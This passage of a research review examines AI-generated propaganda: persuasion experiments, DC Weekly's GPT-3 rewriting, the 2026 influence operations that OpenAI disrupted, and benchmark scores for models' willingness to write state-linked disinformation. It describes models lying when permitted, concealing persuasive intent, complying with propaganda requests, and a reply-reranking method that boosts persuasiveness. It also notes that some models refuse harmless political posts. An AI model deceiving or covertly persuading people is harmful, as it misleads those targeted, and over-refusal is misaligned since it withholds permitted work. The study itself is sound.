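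A propagandist with an open-weight model could copy some of this. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, they generated at least twelve candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method automates the choice among drafts that Goldstein and colleagues simulated with their survey results. However, the researchers trained the predictor on more than 56,000 persuasive conversations with measured outcomes, and an influence operation would have to obtain similar data.

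The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since a large Llama model made more of them when told to make information up but did not become more persuasive.

That result concerns policy questions, where either side can find true arguments, but propagandists often defend false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it, with permission to lie. The standard version of the model raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it, a difference that could easily be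 chance. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6, so lying does help when arguing for a false claim.

These participants did not know that the model might deceive them, which makes the experiment more like propaganda than most experiments are. They were also easy to persuade, because they had picked a theory they were undecided about. A second conversation then corrected the false claims, and belief fell to slightly below its starting level. Targets of a real operation would rarely get such a thorough correction.

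### Campaign advertisements and elite debaters

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. Talking to a chatbot raised the share in favour of making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while watching a 30- to 60-second video raised it by 13.5. The chatbot and the video were both open advocacy on a domestic issue.

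This is the only direct comparison between chatbots and video advertisements in the two experiments. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers compared the chatbots' effect of 13.6 points with an estimate from an earlier study, 5.9 points after adjustment. The second experiment had no advertisements. The chatbots also typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation, far more than a short video can contain, so some of their lead may come from the length and format of a chat.

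Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from the information prompt that had worked best in the British experiments. The prompt made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. A prompting method that works on one model may therefore fail on its successor.

A better test of skill has people and models persuade in the same format. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) built a platform that paired British participants with either a human persuader or a model for a text conversation on one of ten policy issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several older models, all instructed to argue with information.

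The elite human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
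| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Paid research and practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They came back making 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only a point, which could be chance. (The last two rows of the table are not quite comparable, because the 4.6 averages the AI's results over three studies. Within the first study alone, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points.)

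The researchers then made the AI's replies shorter and slower. In the first study, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When its replies were held to about 55 words and 92 seconds, the AI no longer had a lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the slower AI had as many turns as those with the fast one, so longer conversations don't explain the original lead.

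The researchers think persuasiveness depends on the number of factual claims. The limits on length and speed cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. This is good evidence but not proof, since the limits changed length and speed together, and 13 averages are not many. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes in attitude, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied.

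The tie helps explain why single messages and conversations have given such different results. Someone writing an article with no partner waiting for a reply can spend an afternoon on 300 words, so a model's speed doesn't make the finished text more persuasive. In a live exchange, a model's speed lets it give the reader far more material. A troll farm's staff could make up some of the difference by pasting in prepared answers, which the experiment did not allow.

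The experiment resembled covert propaganda in that participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. But the AI argued for ordinary British policies and had no foreign sponsor to hide. The participants were also paid volunteers, who typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation with a stranger.

In September 2026 the researchers went back to the participants, in most cases ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered about their attitudes, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People therefore don't seem to forget machine persuasion faster than human persuasion, which is one way the comparison between GPT-3 and the propagandists might have been misleading. Stafford worried that some respondents agree merely to be helpful. Such politeness is unlikely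 to last ten months, so the remaining 1.9 points mean that some of the original effect was probably real. We can't tell from the follow-up how much of the other 11 points was real.

### Attitudes and actions

Propagandists may care more about people's actions than their opinions. In a further experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some participants had a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the participants got a second bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

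In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested a more political action. They had models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and voting reform. The causes and the organisations behind them were genuine, but the researchers told the models to conceal that they were trying to persuade. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the share who signed was 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points higher than among people who had chatted about something neutral.

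The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not tend to win the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These figures are imprecise because there are so few points, and the first result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they won, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

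Other results from the same experiments are more convincing. The prompt telling the model to persuade with information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at winning signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine every strategy. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had.

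A survey that measures only changes of opinion, as Goldstein and colleagues' did, would miss most of the effect of an operation that aims to rouse people who already agree. It would also be a poor guide to which model or prompt works best for that purpose. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and these participants were paid to talk to the model. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to using AI this way is getting people to talk to it at all.

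## AI in real propaganda campaigns and the dispute over its effects

Real propagandists have to find their own audience, whereas participants in experiments are paid to read. Outsiders rarely see enough of a campaign to tell how using a language model affected it. One exception is DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators began rewriting news with GPT-3 in September 2023, and researchers later collected a nearly complete record of what the site published before and after the switch.

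### DC Weekly before and after GPT-3

The operators invented the site's journalists and at first copied its stories word for word from a few outlets, mostly the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, replacing the source's name with their own site's. In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack and three colleagues report that the site began using AI to rewrite stories on 20 September 2023. From then on, searching for a sentence from an article no longer turned up an original, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched a story that another outlet had run the same day. One article from the first day carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. Later articles contained leftover notes from the model about the slant it had followed, such as cynicism about NATO or a preference for Donald Trump.

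The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier months before that as the baseline. The site still published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch.

The rise probably happened because GPT-3 gave the operators more articles worth stealing. A site that only copies has to use outlets that already share its slant, and there are few of those. GPT-3 could add the slant to a Fox News story or translate a story from Russian state media. The savings on writers that Musser's cost model predicts can't explain the rise, because DC Weekly had no writers to replace and copying an article is less work than having a model rewrite it. The leaked notes also include scores for the importance of source articles, so a model probably helped to choose them.

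The larger pool of sources also widened the site's range of topics. Wack and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero for an article entirely about one topic and rises as an article spreads over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The list of sources is better evidence of breadth, because the entropy average measures how mixed each article is, not how much the articles differ from one another. A site with one article purely about crime and another purely about sport would score zero. Using a separate classifier, the researchers found more about guns, crime and foreign affairs after the switch, and the rise in guns and crime remained after they allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

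To check whether the increase in articles had made them worse, the researchers randomly picked ten articles about the Ukraine war from each period and showed them to 880 Americans, measuring agreement with thesis statements much as Goldstein and colleagues had. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers' ratings of the site's credibility differed by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale between the two periods, and the published p-value implies that a true difference of more than about five points is unlikely. But the sample was about a tenth the size of Goldstein and colleagues', so the survey could have missed a modest loss of persuasiveness. It also left out the new articles on other topics.

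A before-and-after comparison of one site cannot show what would have happened without GPT-3. The operators may have hired staff or received more money at the same time, and the slump before the switch suggests they were already changing something. Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, which gave every news site more to publish. The data after the switch cover only ten weeks, and none of the data show how many people read the articles.

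Whether people read the rewritten news may not have mattered much, because it served mainly to make the site look real enough to host more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. One story claimed that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media posts repeated the claim, as did some members of the US Congress.

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who worked on the DC Weekly study, have since measured how widely such stories circulate. They described their method in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They followed 11 false stories about Zelenskyy's extravagance, which a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 spread over a year and a half. They tracked each story by a word, such as "Cartier", that almost nobody had previously used in connection with him.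 In the week after a story appeared, an average of about 8% of all X posts about Zelenskyy were about that story.

That is a large share for a foreign operation, though it probably overstates the success of a typical story. A count of posts containing "Zelenskyy" and "yacht" includes posts that mock the claim, and the researchers chose well-documented stories, which are more likely to have spread. The language model also explains little of the share. People can easily write eleven stories in 18 months without one, and the operators relied on social media influencers to push the stories to receptive communities. Linvill thinks the operators were trying to change what people talk about rather than what they believe.

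### Campaigns exposed in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The accounts promoted the International Burke Institute (IBI), which claims to be a community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also published an index of national sovereignty that ranks Russia fourth (Šlerka, *International Burke Institute*, 2026). OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 had appeared elsewhere online, some under other authors' names (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

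ChatGPT had a small part in this, writing social media posts and replies, mostly in English, that sent people to the site. The operators told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. It did not write the site's articles or country reports. IBI rejects the accusation that it is not a legitimate think tank. One of its listed experts, Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had nothing to do with IBI (*OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, 2026).

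Typical posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of the third category on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, also judged the reach modest, but she argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institution the operators had built was significant, and that AI was "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" such operations.

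A fake institute is meant to be a source that others cite, so view counts may be the wrong measure of its influence. Šlerka found that reputable media and academic texts had cited the index and several IBI studies. A few such citations could matter more to the operators than thousands of views. ChatGPT did not write the cited material, though the posts it wrote may have drawn attention to it.

Another Russian operation used people for most of the serious writing. It set up a research centre in Latin America that supposedly studied the Indian diaspora, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Local employees, who apparently did not know who they were working for, did much of the research the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as creating fake leaked documents. They aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's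 reputation in the region.

Some operators also use models for work other than writing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants and joined the US argument over data centres. Their operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. This could reduce the cost of running fake accounts, a cost that Musser's model left out. The accounts do not seem to have won an audience, since the headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* describes the result as "basically nothing".

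### Which models will write propaganda

OpenAI could ban these users, but propagandists can switch to a different model. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models from eight developers would help them. Each model was asked to write social media posts promoting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets, excluding claims that a fact-check had found to be true. A model's integrity score is the share of responses in which it declined or removed the harmful content from the claim. Another model scored the responses and agreed with human judges 92% of the time.

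Scores ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 5 scored 86.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol never made a claim more harmful, while the Ministral models did so in more than 60% of their responses, often by inventing details. Model size did not explain the differences.

A high score can partly reflect a general avoidance of politics rather than good judgement, since many of the safer models also refused to write harmless political posts. Most of the Chinese models were far less likely to write when a well-founded claim was critical of China.

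The lowest scores matter more than the average for propagandists' access to AI, because they need only one model that complies. Ministral 14B is open-weight, so Mistral can't stop people from using it. Its small size may matter little for short texts, as the experiments with single messages suggested. So propagandists can still get persuasive text even if the most careful developers block their requests.

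Propagandists who use a monitored model also risk exposing their whole operation. OpenAI found the entire IBI operation by starting from a few AI-generated posts. Discussing nine influence cases in its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic similarly told reporters that it may see an operation on Claude while the operators are still building it, according to a story carried by the Florida radio station WDBO. Musser's model includes only the cost of opening a new account after a ban, which is trivial compared with losing a fake institute that took over a year to build.

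### Is text what propagandists lack?

Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, is on the worried side of the dispute. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), he warned that propagandists could now produce and deliver material with unprecedented efficiency, speed and scale. He spoke after documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to be using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. On this view, writing propaganda used to require money and staff who knew the target's language, and AI has removed both limits. DC Weekly fits the argument fairly well, because its operators published more once a model could write suitable articles.

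In *Don't Panic Yet*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that such fears about elections are overblown. People already have far more to read than they have time for, so additional misinformation mostly goes unread. Those who seek it out tend to be a small group that already agrees with it and already had plenty. Better quality adds little, because propagandists could already make convincing fakes and often found crude ones good enough. Mass persuasion is also hard for anyone, because voters have long-standing loyalties and hear from many other sources.

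People who investigate campaigns have often reached similar conclusions. Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigations of influence operations, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI increases volume and improves translation but does not solve the main problem of getting content in front of people in a credible way. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro, in a talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), found little evidence that language models had amplified propaganda.

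*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, is the most direct test of the early forecasts. It compared nine campaigns with the predictions in the 2023 joint report. Speed and scale had increased as expected, but quality mostly had not. The campaigns' output was full of broken text, stiff synthetic presenters and prompts left in by mistake, and few real people engaged with it. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a GoLaxy campaign as sophisticated as the leaked documents describe.

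Low average engagement can hide a few successes. *More sophistication, less slop*, an analysis by the US security contractor Two Six Technologies, found that a typical Russian or Chinese fake account got one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. But each year an average of 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and got about 20 reactions per post, though some of those reactions came from other fake accounts. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report minimal engagement with posts from CopyCop, a Russian network that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, but they also cite a French government agency's finding that the operation had achieved very high visibility. These findings could both be true if most posts fail and a few stories spread widely, as the Zelenskyy ones did.

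All this evidence comes from detected campaigns, and a prompt left in the text by mistake makes a campaign easier to detect. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers the company's most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Better operations may therefore be missing from the record. This is a reason to be cautious about the sceptics' conclusion, but it isn't evidence that successful hidden campaigns exist.

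Chatbots pose a more substantial challenge to the sceptics because they may provide a new way to distribute propaganda. If a chatbot finds a propaganda site and repeats its claims to a user, the site doesn't need human visitors. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model gave 128 answers on contested matters, and about 70% of them repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. The researchers picked topics on which the models were likely to fail, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users get such answers.

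Chatbots also fail on prominent topics. In October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Cheaply produced text could be more useful for influencing chatbots than on social media, because a propagandist can fill a gap in coverage with many pages that no person would bother to read. The Moscow-based Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and Quelle and colleagues mention suspicions that it was trying to contaminate chatbots' training data and answers.

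People who worry about AI propaganda currently have better evidence that AI helps produce it than that it affects audiences. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) grants that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it unresolved whether those campaigns influence public opinion. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, similarly finds that AI-generated content can match human writing at changing beliefs in experiments, while its use for manipulation in the real world is documented but not yet widespread.

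### How developers class the risk

AI companies have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. The first version, from 2023, included persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the tracked categories and said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as the one that exposed IBI.

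The revised framework covers severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or irreversible. Propaganda does not fit the last two conditions well. States produced it long before language models, and in the experiments most of its effect on attitudes faded within months. A false story released two days before an election is a harder case, because it might do damage before anyone can correct it.

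Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, citing its own research on how generative AI manipulates people. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with the model, causing severe harm. The reference to interactions suggests a focus on conversation, where experiments have found the clearest advantage for AI, so a model that can only write articles as well as a Russian propagandist would probably not qualify.

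The choice of category matters because a company can delay a model's release until safeguards are ready if its framework tracks the capability, whereas it investigates misuse only once people are using the model.
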